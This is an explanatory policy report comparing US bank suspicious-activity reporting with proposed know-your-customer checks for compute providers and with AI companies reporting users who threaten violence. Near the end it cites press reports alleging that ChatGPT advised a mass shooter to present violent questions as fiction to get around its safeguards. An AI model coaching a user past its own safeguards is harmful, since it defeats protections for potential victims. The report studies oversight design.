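# Bank suspicious activity reporting as a model for AI oversight

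## How US banks identify customers and report suspicious ones

Suspicious activity reporting is a system in which banks confidentially tell the government about customers whose transactions look criminal. In the United States it is based on the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), a 1970 law that Congress has amended many times. The same law requires banks to identify their customers and report large cash transactions, whether or not anything seems wrong. Banks send the reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury.

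Since 2023, researchers and officials have proposed duties similar to those of banks for two kinds of AI business: compute providers, which rent out the chips on which developers train and run AI models, and model providers, which run models and give users access to them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a plan taken directly from banking, in which companies renting out very large amounts of computing power would verify who their customers are and report high-risk customers to the government. Bankers call such checks "know your customer" (KYC). Congress and the Treasury built up the banking rules in stages over more than thirty years, often to fix problems with earlier rules.

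### The 1970 Act and the cash report

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 in response to reports of people carrying bags of cash of doubtful origin into banks, according to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act History and Law* (2025), a manual for its examiners. Lawmakers also worried that Americans were using other countries' bank secrecy laws to hide crimes. The law's misleading name refers to this secrecy, which it aims to limit. The Act required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, identify the people making them, and keep records that would let investigators trace the money later. Banks must keep some of those records for up to five years, according to the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors.

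A bank files a currency transaction report (CTR) when a person's cash deposits, or cash withdrawals, total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank doesn't have to suspect anything or exercise any judgment.

Several members of Congress objected to this part of the law, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They argued that reports on domestic cash had little to do with foreign bank secrecy and would invade customers' privacy. The bill passed anyway, the Treasury issued the first rules in 1972, and the Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1974. Congress had left the Treasury wide discretion over which businesses to cover and which reports to require, so the Treasury could later extend the rules to casinos, insurers and dealers in virtual currency.

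Egan and Heim write, however, that regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, including the CTR requirement, between 1972 and 1985, and that few institutions complied. In February 1985, the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to a felony for failing to report $1.2 billion in cash transactions with nine foreign banks. Its $500,000 fine was a record at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Capitol Hill Probers Still Zero in on Bank of Boston*.

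The case led auditors at many other banks to recheck their records, and in a single week several major banks announced that they too had not fully complied with the reporting rules, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bank of Boston reassures shareholders*. The Los Angeles Times' *Banks quadrupled their reports of cash transfers* (1986) reported that the IRS, which collected the forms at the time, received 68,218 in January 1985 and more than 270,000 a month a year later.

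Front-page coverage of a felony conviction, and the fear of being next, seem likelier causes of this than the size of the fine. The Bank of Boston's $500,000 fine was about 0.04% of the cash it had failed to report. The penalties that followed were bigger but still modest. Crocker, a California bank that had taken in large cash shipments from Hong Kong, was fined $2 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Crocker Fined $2 Million; Kept Cash Dealings Quiet*. Bank of America was fined $4.75 million in early 1986. The Treasury counted 17,000 violations in that case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *B of A Fined $4.75 Million for Not Reporting Cash Dealings*, so the fine was roughly $280 per violation.

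### How structuring became a crime

Once banks began reporting cash transactions over $10,000, customers had a reason to keep theirs below that amount. Someone with $30,000 in cash could make four smaller deposits on different days, or at different banks, without triggering a report. Splitting an activity this way, so that each part stays below a reporting threshold, is called structuring.

Congress made structuring a criminal offense in October 1986, according to the amendment history printed with the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. Egan and Heim mistakenly credit the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act, the counterterrorism law that followed the September 11 attacks. That Act only widened the offense, for example to cover cash reports by businesses outside finance. Prosecutors had needed the 1986 law because several federal appeals courts did not regard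 structuring as a crime, according to the Department of Justice's *Structuring*. The law took effect in January 1987, so a fixed, public threshold had been in place for almost fifteen years before evading it was clearly illegal.

FinCEN defines structuring as conducting cash transactions in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, to avoid a currency transaction report (CTR). It is illegal even if the money is lawful. After some years of dispute over what the person has to know, a sharply divided Supreme Court held in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had never gathered that evidence. In September 1994, Congress removed the requirement. The maximum sentence is now five years in prison, or ten if the person was also breaking another federal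 law or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

### Suspicion reports arrive in the 1990s

Banks file CTRs on large cash transactions whether or not they look suspicious. By the early 1990s they were filing millions, mostly on legitimate business, and Congress began to look for ways to reduce the number. Investigators wanted a more selective report. The Annunzio-Wylie Act of 1992 gave them the suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report that a financial institution files when it suspects that a customer's transaction involves crime.

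Banks used to report suspected crimes on criminal referral forms, which the 1992 Act eliminated, according to a speech James Freis gave as FinCEN's director. The current system dates from 1996, when FinCEN issued the rule that gave depository institutions a single form, a single place to send it and a single database. The Treasury had created FinCEN in 1990 because, according to FinCEN's timeline, financial investigations lacked analysts and resources.

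So the duty to report suspicion, which AI proposals most often borrow, came more than twenty years after the duty to count cash.

### Knowing the customer

The 2001 PATRIOT Act added most of what people now mean by KYC. The 1970 Act had required banks to identify people who made large cash transactions, and the PATRIOT Act required them to have a program for identifying everyone who opens an account. For an individual, the bank must collect and verify at least a name, date of birth, address and identification number. According to FinCEN's *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*, the PATRIOT Act also extended compliance programs to all financial institutions, required closer checks on private banking clients and on accounts held for foreign banks, and prohibited dealings with foreign shell banks.

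The bank identifies each customer, then does due diligence to learn what the customer does and how risky that is. It looks more closely at riskier customers and keeps monitoring every account. If the customer is a company, the bank also looks for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. FinCEN sets the ownership threshold at 25%.

The rules on identifying a company's owners are loosening a little. FinCEN already exempts banks from identifying the owners again each time the company opens another account. In November 2026 it proposed writing that exemption into the regulation and specifying what banks must collect about each owner, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026).

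These checks identify the customer and give the bank an idea of what is normal for them. One of the legal grounds for a SAR is that a transaction is not the kind the customer would be expected to make, which a bank could hardly judge from a name alone.

Other countries have similar rules largely because of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries set up in 1989. FATF publishes 40 recommendations, which member countries enact in their own law, and lists the jurisdictions that fall short. Its members then apply extra checks to customers from those jurisdictions, which makes noncompliance expensive for a country's banks. National agencies like FinCEN also share intelligence through the Egmont Group, which had 166 members when Egan and Heim wrote.

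### From alert to filing

A suspicious activity report (SAR) usually begins with an alert, from monitoring software that flags a pattern or a teller who notices something odd. An analyst then compares the alert with what the bank knows about the customer, and someone with authority decides whether to file. There is no single standard for how closely a bank must monitor activity, but FinCEN expects monitoring in proportion to the bank's products, locations and customers.

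The legal test for that decision is in the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the government's online text of the regulation. A bank must file if a transaction involves at least $5,000, alone or added to others, and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" one of the following:

- the money comes from crime, or the transaction is meant to disguise money that does;
- the customer designed the transaction to evade BSA requirements, which includes structuring;
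- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

The reporting duty also covers attempted transactions. It applies when a bank has "reason to suspect" a transaction, so a bank can break the rule by missing what it should have noticed. Banks may also voluntarily report transactions below the threshold. Money transmitters, which send funds on a customer's behalf, have a parallel duty under the eCFR's *Reports by money services businesses of suspicious transactions*, with a threshold of generally $2,000.

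The bank must file a report within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may justify one. This detection can come later than a computer alert. If the bank has no suspect, it may take another 30 days to find one, but it must file within 60 days of detection. It must also telephone law enforcement immediately about urgent matters, such as ongoing money laundering. It keeps a copy of the report and the supporting documents for five years and hands them over if investigators or examiners ask.

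Neither the bank nor its staff may tell anyone involved in the transaction that a suspicious activity report (SAR) exists. A bank that receives a subpoena for a SAR must refuse it and notify FinCEN. The PATRIOT Act added a similar prohibition for officials, as FinCEN (2010) explained when it tightened the confidentiality rules. The secrecy covers the report but not the underlying facts, so deposit slips and account statements remain ordinary business records.

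In return, the bank gets a safe harbor. A customer cannot successfully sue it for making the report or for not telling the customer about it. The protection also covers voluntary reports and individual employees.

A bank that fails to report has no matching protection. It can face civil penalties, forfeiture or prosecution, and a willful violation carries up to five years in prison. Filing is therefore nearly always safer for the bank, even when the suspicion is weak. This leads to defensive reporting, in which banks report weakly suspicious cases to avoid punishment for missing one they should have reported.

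FinCEN delegates most of the examining to the banking regulators, and to the IRS for firms that no federal bank regulator supervises. Examiners review the whole compliance program as well as individual reports. An April 2026 proposal, set out in FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), describes that program as four pillars: internal controls, independent testing, a compliance officer based in the United States, and staff training. Under the proposal, a bank with a properly designed program would generally face enforcement only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. In July, Campbell (2026) reported a similar plan from the Federal Reserve in *Fed proposal calls for higher threshold for BSA/AML citation*. Both plans would weaken the incentive to report defensively, at least in theory.

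### When a report is not needed

In October 2025, FinCEN and four other federal regulators published guidance on what the SAR rules do not require. The guidance did not change the law. The Treasury official who announced it said its aim was to "de-prioritize low-value activity" (FinCEN, 2025).

Under FinCEN (2025) guidance, a cash deposit near the $10,000 threshold for a currency transaction report (CTR), or a series of such deposits, is not enough by itself to require a suspicious activity report (SAR). The bank needs some reason to think the customer is trying to avoid the CTR. Banks do not have to record why they decided against filing a SAR. If they choose to, a short statement will usually do.

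Such a system can grow without anyone deciding that it should. In 2000 FinCEN suggested, as a rule of thumb, that banks file a new suspicious activity report (SAR) at least every 90 days on suspicious activity that continues. Over the years banks came to treat the suggestion as an obligation to review the customer separately after every SAR. FinCEN took 25 years to state plainly that no such obligation exists.

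Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in September 2026 that the department was also considering higher dollar thresholds for both CTRs and SARs, and might take into account how long a bank has known the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

### Four deposits of $9,500

Suppose a customer deposits $9,500 in cash on Monday and does the same on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. The total is $38,000.

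The bank doesn't have to file a currency transaction report (CTR), because the test applies to each business day separately and the cash doesn't exceed $10,000 on any day. If the customer had deposited another $600 at a different branch on Monday, that day's total would have been $10,100 and the bank would have had to file.

Whether the bank must file a SAR depends on more than the size of the deposits, because each one already exceeds the $5,000 minimum. If the customer runs a busy restaurant that has deposited about $9,500 a day for years, the software may raise an alert, but an analyst can close it in minutes and, under the 2025 guidance, need not record why.

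If the customer is instead a salaried office worker who had never deposited cash before, and who asked the teller on Monday what size of deposit leads to paperwork, the bank has reason to suspect structuring and must file. Without the question to the teller, the case is less clear, and two careful banks could well decide it differently. The guidance rules out filing on the numbers alone, but the deposits are unusual for this customer, and if the bank can find no reasonable explanation, the third ground in the rule seems to apply.

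If the bank detects the pattern on Friday, it has 30 days from then to file a SAR, because it knows who the suspect is. The report goes into FinCEN's database, where law enforcement agencies and the bank's regulators can see it. Filing does not freeze the money, so the balance still shows $38,000. The bank cannot tell the customer about the report, even if it later closes the account, so an innocent customer gets no chance to explain. Someone guilty of structuring may first hear of the matter from an investigator, and could be prosecuted even if all the money was earned legally.

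If the deposits continue, the bank may use FinCEN's optional timetable, under which it files a first report on day 30 and, after another 90 days of activity, a second report by day 150.

### The parts a designer can copy

The United States introduced the parts of this system at different times, so it has already tried some without the others. Banks filed threshold reports for two decades without suspicion reports, and for most of that time without a ban on structuring. Some parts still depend on each other. A company that had to report its suspicions but had no safe harbor would risk a lawsuit with every filing.

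| Part | What a US bank does | Origin | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Verifies each customer, and checks riskier ones and company owners more closely | 1970 for large cash transactions; 2001 for account holders generally | Documents or registers to check against |
| Threshold reports | Files a CTR for cash above $10,000 in one business day | 1970 Act, 1972 rules | A quantity the bank can count, and a ban on structuring (1986) |
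| Suspicion reports | Files a SAR within 30 days, or 60 if it has no suspect | 1992 Act, 1996 rule | Knowledge of what is normal for the customer |
| Secrecy | Tells nobody involved that a report exists | 1992; wider ban on disclosure by officials in 2001 | Rules that bind the officials who read reports as well as the bank |
| Legal protection | Relies on the safe harbor if a customer sues | 1992; clarified in 2001 | A statute, since it takes away other people's right to sue |
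| Central receiving agency | Sends every report to FinCEN | Agency in 1990; single filing point in 1996 | One form, one database and analysts to use them |

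## Customer checks for companies that rent out computing power

US export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks for compute providers partly to close this gap. They also wanted the government to know who was training the most capable models, both in the US and abroad. When they wrote, US cloud providers did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips.

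They argued against banning Chinese customers outright, because a ban would take business from US providers and push China toward its own chips. A provider that rents out chips can also see how much computing each customer uses and cut the customer off at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip once it has been exported.

### The proposal step by step

The scheme that Egan and Heim describe would work roughly like this:

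1. The government sets a threshold in total computing operations, high enough to catch only the largest AI projects. They suggest starting at the amount used to train models such as GPT-4, and reviewing the figure regularly, since better algorithms let developers do more with less.
2. The provider counts each customer's chip-hours (one chip rented for one hour), which it already records for billing, and converts them into operations.
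3. Warnings go off at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, so that the provider can finish its checks before the customer gets there.
4. The provider collects the company's proof of incorporation, directors and tax number, and the names, birth dates, nationalities and addresses of its key staff and beneficial owners. It checks these against government registers, and asks what the computing is for and whether the customer will sublet it.
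5. The provider reports any customer that matches a "high-risk" profile defined by the government.
6. If a customer reaches the threshold without having passed the checks, the provider cuts off access. The government could also order it to stop serving a customer that breaks the rules.

Most of these checks would happen before the customer used any chips, because the customer usually has to negotiate an order this large with a sales team. It involves thousands of scarce chips and a contract worth tens of millions of dollars. The running count is for customers who start small and grow.

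### Profiles instead of suspicions

Under this plan, a compute provider would compare customers with profiles written by officials, whereas a bank relies on its own staff's suspicion. Some of the suggested profiles only require checking whether a customer is on a list, such as the Treasury's sanctions list or the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organizations that generally need a license to receive certain US technology. Another profile is a customer who requests far more computing power than today's leading models need.

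Lookups are easy to audit because a regulator can repeat one and see whether the provider should have reported. The provider therefore has less reason to report defensively. But a lookup finds only what officials thought of in advance. Some of the other profiles require judgment, since a provider would have to decide whether a customer has "strong links to a country of concern" or whether the source of its funding is unclear. If regulators punished wrong answers to those questions, providers would probably over-report, as banks do.

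Providers would also have less information than banks. A bank sees each payment, while a compute provider generally sees the type and number of chips, how they are networked and how long they run. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which technically prevents them from seeing a customer's data. Egan and Heim want to preserve that privacy, so their plan relies on the details of the order. The provider would reassess a customer whose usage departs from the stated purpose, for example if the customer said it would run a finished model but the usage looks like training. This is the plan's closest equivalent to a bank's check for transactions that are unusual for a customer.

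The paper leaves out inference, the computing used to run models after training. Someone who obtained a dangerous model that another developer had trained could run it with a tiny fraction of the computing power set as the threshold. Bills for chip-hours also don't show whether a customer used them for training or inference, so the operator of a popular chatbot could cross the threshold without training anything. The provider would then have to check a customer the scheme wasn't meant to cover, or accept the customer's claim that it wasn't training a model.

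### 70 million chip-hours

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, the figure that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used for reports on large training runs. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for training, can perform about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in AI training. Real training jobs don't keep a chip fully busy. At 40% utilization, one chip-hour yields

10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations.

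Reaching 10^26 therefore takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 25,000 chips running for about 117 days. If one provider supplies all of them, the 50% warning comes around day 58 and the 80% warning around day 93.

If the customer instead splits the job equally among five providers, each supplies 5,000 chips for the same 117 days. Each counts 14 million chip-hours, which is 20% of the threshold, so none of them receives a warning. Splitting the job among three providers would also avoid a warning, since each would count only 33%.

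This is the computing version of structuring. Egan and Heim expected people to try it but thought it would be difficult, because developers prefer a single large cluster with fast connections between the chips. They also expected most customers to be far above or far below the threshold. That may be true of customers with nothing to hide, but a public threshold gives others a reason to stay just below it, as the $10,000 threshold for cash reports did.

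At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, each of the five orders is worth $28 million, so someone in sales would know the customer. But the scheme wouldn't require the provider to check who owned the customer or to tell the government. Finding the pattern would require comparing customer records across competing providers, which antitrust law may restrict.

The conversion from chip-hours to operations matters almost as much as the threshold. If the rule counted each chip's theoretical maximum instead of 40% of it, every chip-hour would count for two and a half times as much, and each of the five providers would exactly reach the 50% warning. This version is also easier to apply, because the provider doesn't need to know how busy the chips were. But adding a sixth provider would lower each share to 42%, below the warning. Setting the first warning at about 10% would be more effective, but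 it would require checking more customers.

Either way, the count overstates the computing power used to train the finished model, because developers also run experiments and repeat failed runs. Egan and Heim estimate that total usage can be two to four times what the actual training took.

### US rules for cloud customers since 2021

The United States had already started on customer checks for cloud computing, but to combat cyberattacks. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify and record the identity of foreign account holders. The order covered infrastructure accounts of any size. Egan and Heim suggested building on it, with light checks for everyone and thorough ones above their threshold.

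In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to carry out the order. Cloud providers would have needed a program for identifying foreign customers and their beneficial owners, much like a bank's. They would also have had to report transactions in which a foreign customer could train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The training itself would have triggered the report, whether or not the provider suspected anything, so the report resembled a CTR more than a SAR.

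The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had called for the training reports, but left in place the 2021 order that the identity checks were based on. The proposal appears to have stalled. Commerce's November 2026 rule amends the export regulations but does not adopt the proposal.

The Commerce Department advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department explicit power to control remote access to restricted chips. The House passed one version in September 2024 and another in January 2026.

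A June 2026 bill comes closer to suspicious activity reporting. The Cloud Security Act, introduced by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need" to report. If providers don't report because they fear being sued, they have the same problem that the safe harbor solves for banks. The bill also suggests that its sponsors saw no adequate reporting duty in force as of June.

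### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 comes from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. It attaches conditions to chips rather than to cloud accounts. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. If a data center abroad starts serving such a customer later, its owner or operator needs the license. (Anyone who searches the text for "AI" will find mostly "super intelligence", the term a recent executive order prescribes.)

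"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The unit measures how much a set of chips can compute at once, so no one has to add up usage over months. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them.

A limit on capacity works much better against splitting. In the example above, each of the five providers supplies 5,000 chips, more than six times the limit. A Chinese customer would have to spread its 25,000 chips over 33 data centers to stay under the limit at each, and Morrison Foerster notes that data centers networked to work as one count together. The limit also applies without anyone having to determine whether the customer is training a model or running one, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says it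 intends to cover both.

The rule spreads its duties over several kinds of business:

| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters | "Robust due diligence" on customers, including direct or indirect ownership or control from China and the other listed places |
| Licensing | Exporters and others who transfer chips; owners or operators of data centers abroad whose customers change | A license before supplying the chips or the computing; for services that began before the rule, a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027 |
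| Reporting | Companies sending chips to US-headquartered firms in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Reports to Commerce, in exchange for not needing the license that other shipments to those countries require |
| Records | Parties to transactions under the export regulations | The regulations' general recordkeeping duty, normally five years |

The rule's summary describes no duty to report a suspicious customer. A data center has to learn enough about its customers to tell whether it needs a license, and if it applies for one, the government learns about the customer from the application. The data center applies openly and in advance, unlike a bank filing a SAR, and officials decide whether to grant the license.

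"Knowledge" in export law includes being aware that something is very likely true, so a company can't protect itself by declining to look. In that respect, the rule is similar to the "reason to suspect" standard for banks.

Much of what Egan and Heim wanted to see falls outside the rule. A US company, or one from most allied countries, could train the largest model in the world on rented chips without any check under it. The rule also seems not to cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there are never exported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the target as data centers "in third countries". The license requirement for data centers exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, even for Chinese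 firms.

The rule's details may still change, since Commerce is taking comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how the rule counts linked data centers together. The firm also calls some assertions in the rule about the legality of earlier data center deals "contestable".

### Finding the owner

A Chinese company could avoid these checks by renting through a new company in another country, or in Delaware, registered in someone else's name. Egan and Heim recognized this risk and hoped that a new US ownership register would reduce it. From January 2024, most small companies registered in the United States had to tell FinCEN who their beneficial owners were.

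In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, including Delaware shell companies, from its register of company owners. The register now covers only foreign companies that have registered to do business in a US state, and they don't have to name owners who are US persons. FinCEN made the change by regulation and the statute is still in place, so a later administration could reverse it the same way.

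This is a smaller loss for compute providers than for investigators, because providers could never have searched the register themselves. The law opened it to government agencies and, with the customer's consent, to financial institutions. A KYC scheme for computing would have needed an amendment to give providers access. Investigators could have compared what a customer told its provider with what it had told FinCEN.

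That leaves the provider with only the customer's own account of who owns the company. Egan and Heim point out that a company will have this information ready because its bank asks for it too, but a dishonest company can give its bank and its cloud provider the same false answer. The two also suggest that government staff investigate and spot-check customers directly, which seems more promising. Banks have millions of business customers, while very few companies rent computing on this scale, so a small team could check a large share of them.

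### Exchanges, wallets and privately owned chips

Customer checks by compute providers miss anyone who owns enough chips that they don't need to rent. Financial regulators have had a similar problem with cryptocurrency, which people can hold and send without a bank.

In 2013 FinCEN applied the BSA to virtual currency intermediaries by issuing guidance that companies exchanging the currency for customers were money transmitters, which the law already covered. People who only used the currency to buy things were not covered. In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which extended the BSA to issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The BSA still did not cover wallets that people control themselves, since no company stands between the owner and the money. FinCEN proposed in December 2020 that banks and exchanges report large transfers to and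 from such wallets, but the Biden administration never adopted the rule.

FinCEN needed only a guidance document to apply its rules to the exchanges, because the BSA gives the Treasury wide discretion. Commerce has no comparable statute for domestic cloud customers. Egan and Heim thought an executive order might be enough to cover cloud providers, but that the government would probably need further authority to cover companies that sell chips or train models on their own.

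Privately owned chips resemble those self-held wallets, but the gap they leave is more serious. Anyone can set up a wallet for free, whereas the 25,000 chips in the example would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The developers who escape the checks by owning their hardware are therefore some of the largest, such as Google and Meta. A scheme meant to show the government who is training the most powerful models would miss several of the companies doing it. But these companies are few and well known, so the government could directly require them to report large training runs.

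For less visible owners, the chip seller is the closest equivalent to an exchange. Only a few companies design large AI chips, which are hard to buy in bulk unnoticed, and the November rule already requires exporters to investigate their customers. For sales inside the United States, Congress could require sellers to make similar checks and report large deliveries. Officials would then know who had the capacity for a very large training run, but they would still have to ask the owner how the chips were being used. They would also lose track of chips resold privately unless the requirements covered resales.

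## Reports by AI companies about users who may cause harm

In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenarios involving gun violence. According to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, about a dozen employees reviewed the posts, and the company banned the account without telling the police. On February 10, 2026, the user killed two family members at home and six people at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Mother Jones, 2026).

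OpenAI decided that the account did not meet its threshold for calling the police. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will refer the case. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account today. After the shooter's name became public, the company found a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

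A looser threshold does nothing about cases already closed unless someone reopens them. OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to look again at past cases, according to the law professor Robert Diab, in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*

OpenAI broke no law by staying silent because, as Van Dort points out, neither Canada nor the United States required companies to report credible threats of violence. The US Stored Communications Act generally prohibits providers from giving customers' communications to the government. It makes an exception if the provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that disclosure can't wait. A model provider may therefore report a user to an authority (a "misuse report" here), but it decides for itself when to do so.

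### Anthropic's calls to the police

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has also reported users. On September 26, 2026, a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, and the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and a human review team read and reported them. Deputies arrested her at home, and she now faces a felony charge, according to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). The sheriff said she described using AI as a "diary". The offense carries up to 15 years in prison, according to *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026).

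An earlier case, in San Francisco, became public in September 2026. A user had told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he wrote this on a Friday and Anthropic notified the police the following Tuesday. The man said he had been joking, and the police had not arrested him by early September.

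Anthropic refused to show the San Francisco police the messages, citing an internal policy, according to The American Prospect. The police therefore had to rely on Anthropic's interpretation of them, although the exact words matter when someone claims to have been joking. A bank, by contrast, must hand over the documents behind a SAR if investigators ask.

Anthropic has published two different thresholds for disclosing user information. Constantin reported that its privacy policy allows disclosure that is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". Its page on government requests, which Dellinger quotes, has an exception for emergencies that may lead to "imminent physical harm or death". A threat to burn down an empty building next month might meet the first threshold but would not meet the second.

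Other companies are no clearer. Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno studied the published terms and technical documents of Anthropic, Baidu and Meta for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. According to Brinsa, they found detailed rules for users but very little about who inside the company handles a violation.

### Three models for a legal duty

US law already requires online providers to report any child sexual abuse material they learn of on their services to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that forwards the reports to law enforcement. The law does not require providers to look for the material. The largest providers can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure to report, and more for later ones. Van Dort proposes a similar duty to report serious threats of violence, with a tipline where experts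 would decide which reports the police should see.

*Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025) compares the child-abuse-material law with the recordkeeping half of the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA). Under a version modeled on the BSA, AI companies would have to keep records of certain high-risk interactions, and the government would need legal process to see them. The proposal covers only catastrophic misuse, such as building biological weapons or hacking critical infrastructure. Possible safeguards include scanning only for predefined warning signs, deleting records after a fixed period, and prohibiting the police from using them for anything else.

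In *Regulating tech companies like banks*, Wheeler (2026) proposes penalizing AI companies the way FinCEN penalizes banks. Wheeler writes that FinCEN fines a bank for having an inadequate program to catch money launderers, not for letting a single one through. AI companies would have to identify customers who use their models at scale through an API (a connection for other software), monitor for malware, weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse material, and report suspicious use to a central agency. Examiners would test the monitoring. Wheeler argues that lawmakers know how to write such a rule, but that nobody knows how to write one that specifies safe training.

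Wheeler contrasts this plan with California's SB 53, which requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The law covers only catastrophic events and caps fines at $1 million.

Canada's government chose a milder approach in Bill C-34, the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), which it introduced in June. The bill would apply to chatbots with many users, and to smaller ones that the government designates as risky. Four of its sections bear on reports to the police:

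- Section 12 says that companies do not have to search proactively for harmful content.
- Section 17 tells a new Digital Safety Commission to write guidelines on when a company "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).
- Section 51 covers users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure themselves or someone else. The chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct them to a crisis service where they can reach a human being.
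- Section 58 requires a company to disclose its criteria for notifying the police, "if any", along with how many times it did so and which agencies it told.

None of these sections requires a company to call the police. A company could comply with section 58 by publishing a statement that it has no criteria and has never made a report. The bill was not yet law at the end of September 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026), but Diab told the news agency that it was likely to pass.

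### What to report, and how sure to be

Wheeler's list of harms and the Canadian bill require different kinds of judgment. Someone who uses a coding model to hack a company commits the crime through the service, so the provider has a record of it. Wheeler notes that in 2025 Anthropic found a user who had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. A report about this user would resemble a SAR, because it would describe what the customer had already done. A report about a possible shooting is instead a prediction based on what someone typed.

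Diab opposes a legal duty to report threats, expecting that it would lead companies to send the police large numbers of ambiguous cases and lead users to stop discussing difficult feelings with chatbots. Violent messages can be ambiguous because people ask chatbots for help with crime novels and video games, or just vent. Even clinicians find it hard to assess threats, though they know a patient's history and whether the patient can get a weapon. An AI company usually knows neither.

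This objection is strong against mandatory reports about violence but much weaker against reports about hacking or fraud. Even for violence, Diab's own account of Tumbler Ridge partly undercuts it. The police had made several mental-health calls to the shooter's home, and had seized guns there and later returned them. A report would have added OpenAI's messages to this context, which OpenAI lacked, though nobody knows whether the police would have acted on it.

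If companies ignored anything that looks like fiction, they could miss dangerous users who present their questions about violence as fiction. Press reports in September alleged that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter to do this to get around its safeguards, according to The Canadian Press.

The existing rules and proposals differ in how sure a company has to be:

| Rule | When the company reports | Must it look for cases? | Who receives the report |
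|---|---|---|---|
| US bank SAR rule | It knows, suspects or has reason to suspect a crime | Yes | FinCEN |
| US child-abuse-material law | It actually knows of the material | No | NCMEC |
| US emergency exception | It may report if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury | No | A government agency |
| OpenAI's policy in June 2025 | It sees credible and imminent planning | No, but it chose to | Police |
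| Guidelines under Bill C-34 | It "should" report on reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury | No | RCMP |

Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, called reporting every suspicion "just not workable" in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). The police couldn't handle the volume, and they would learn about a lot of harmless behavior. But Laidlaw thinks the police should investigate when a company has real concerns about someone's safety, even if no attack is imminent.

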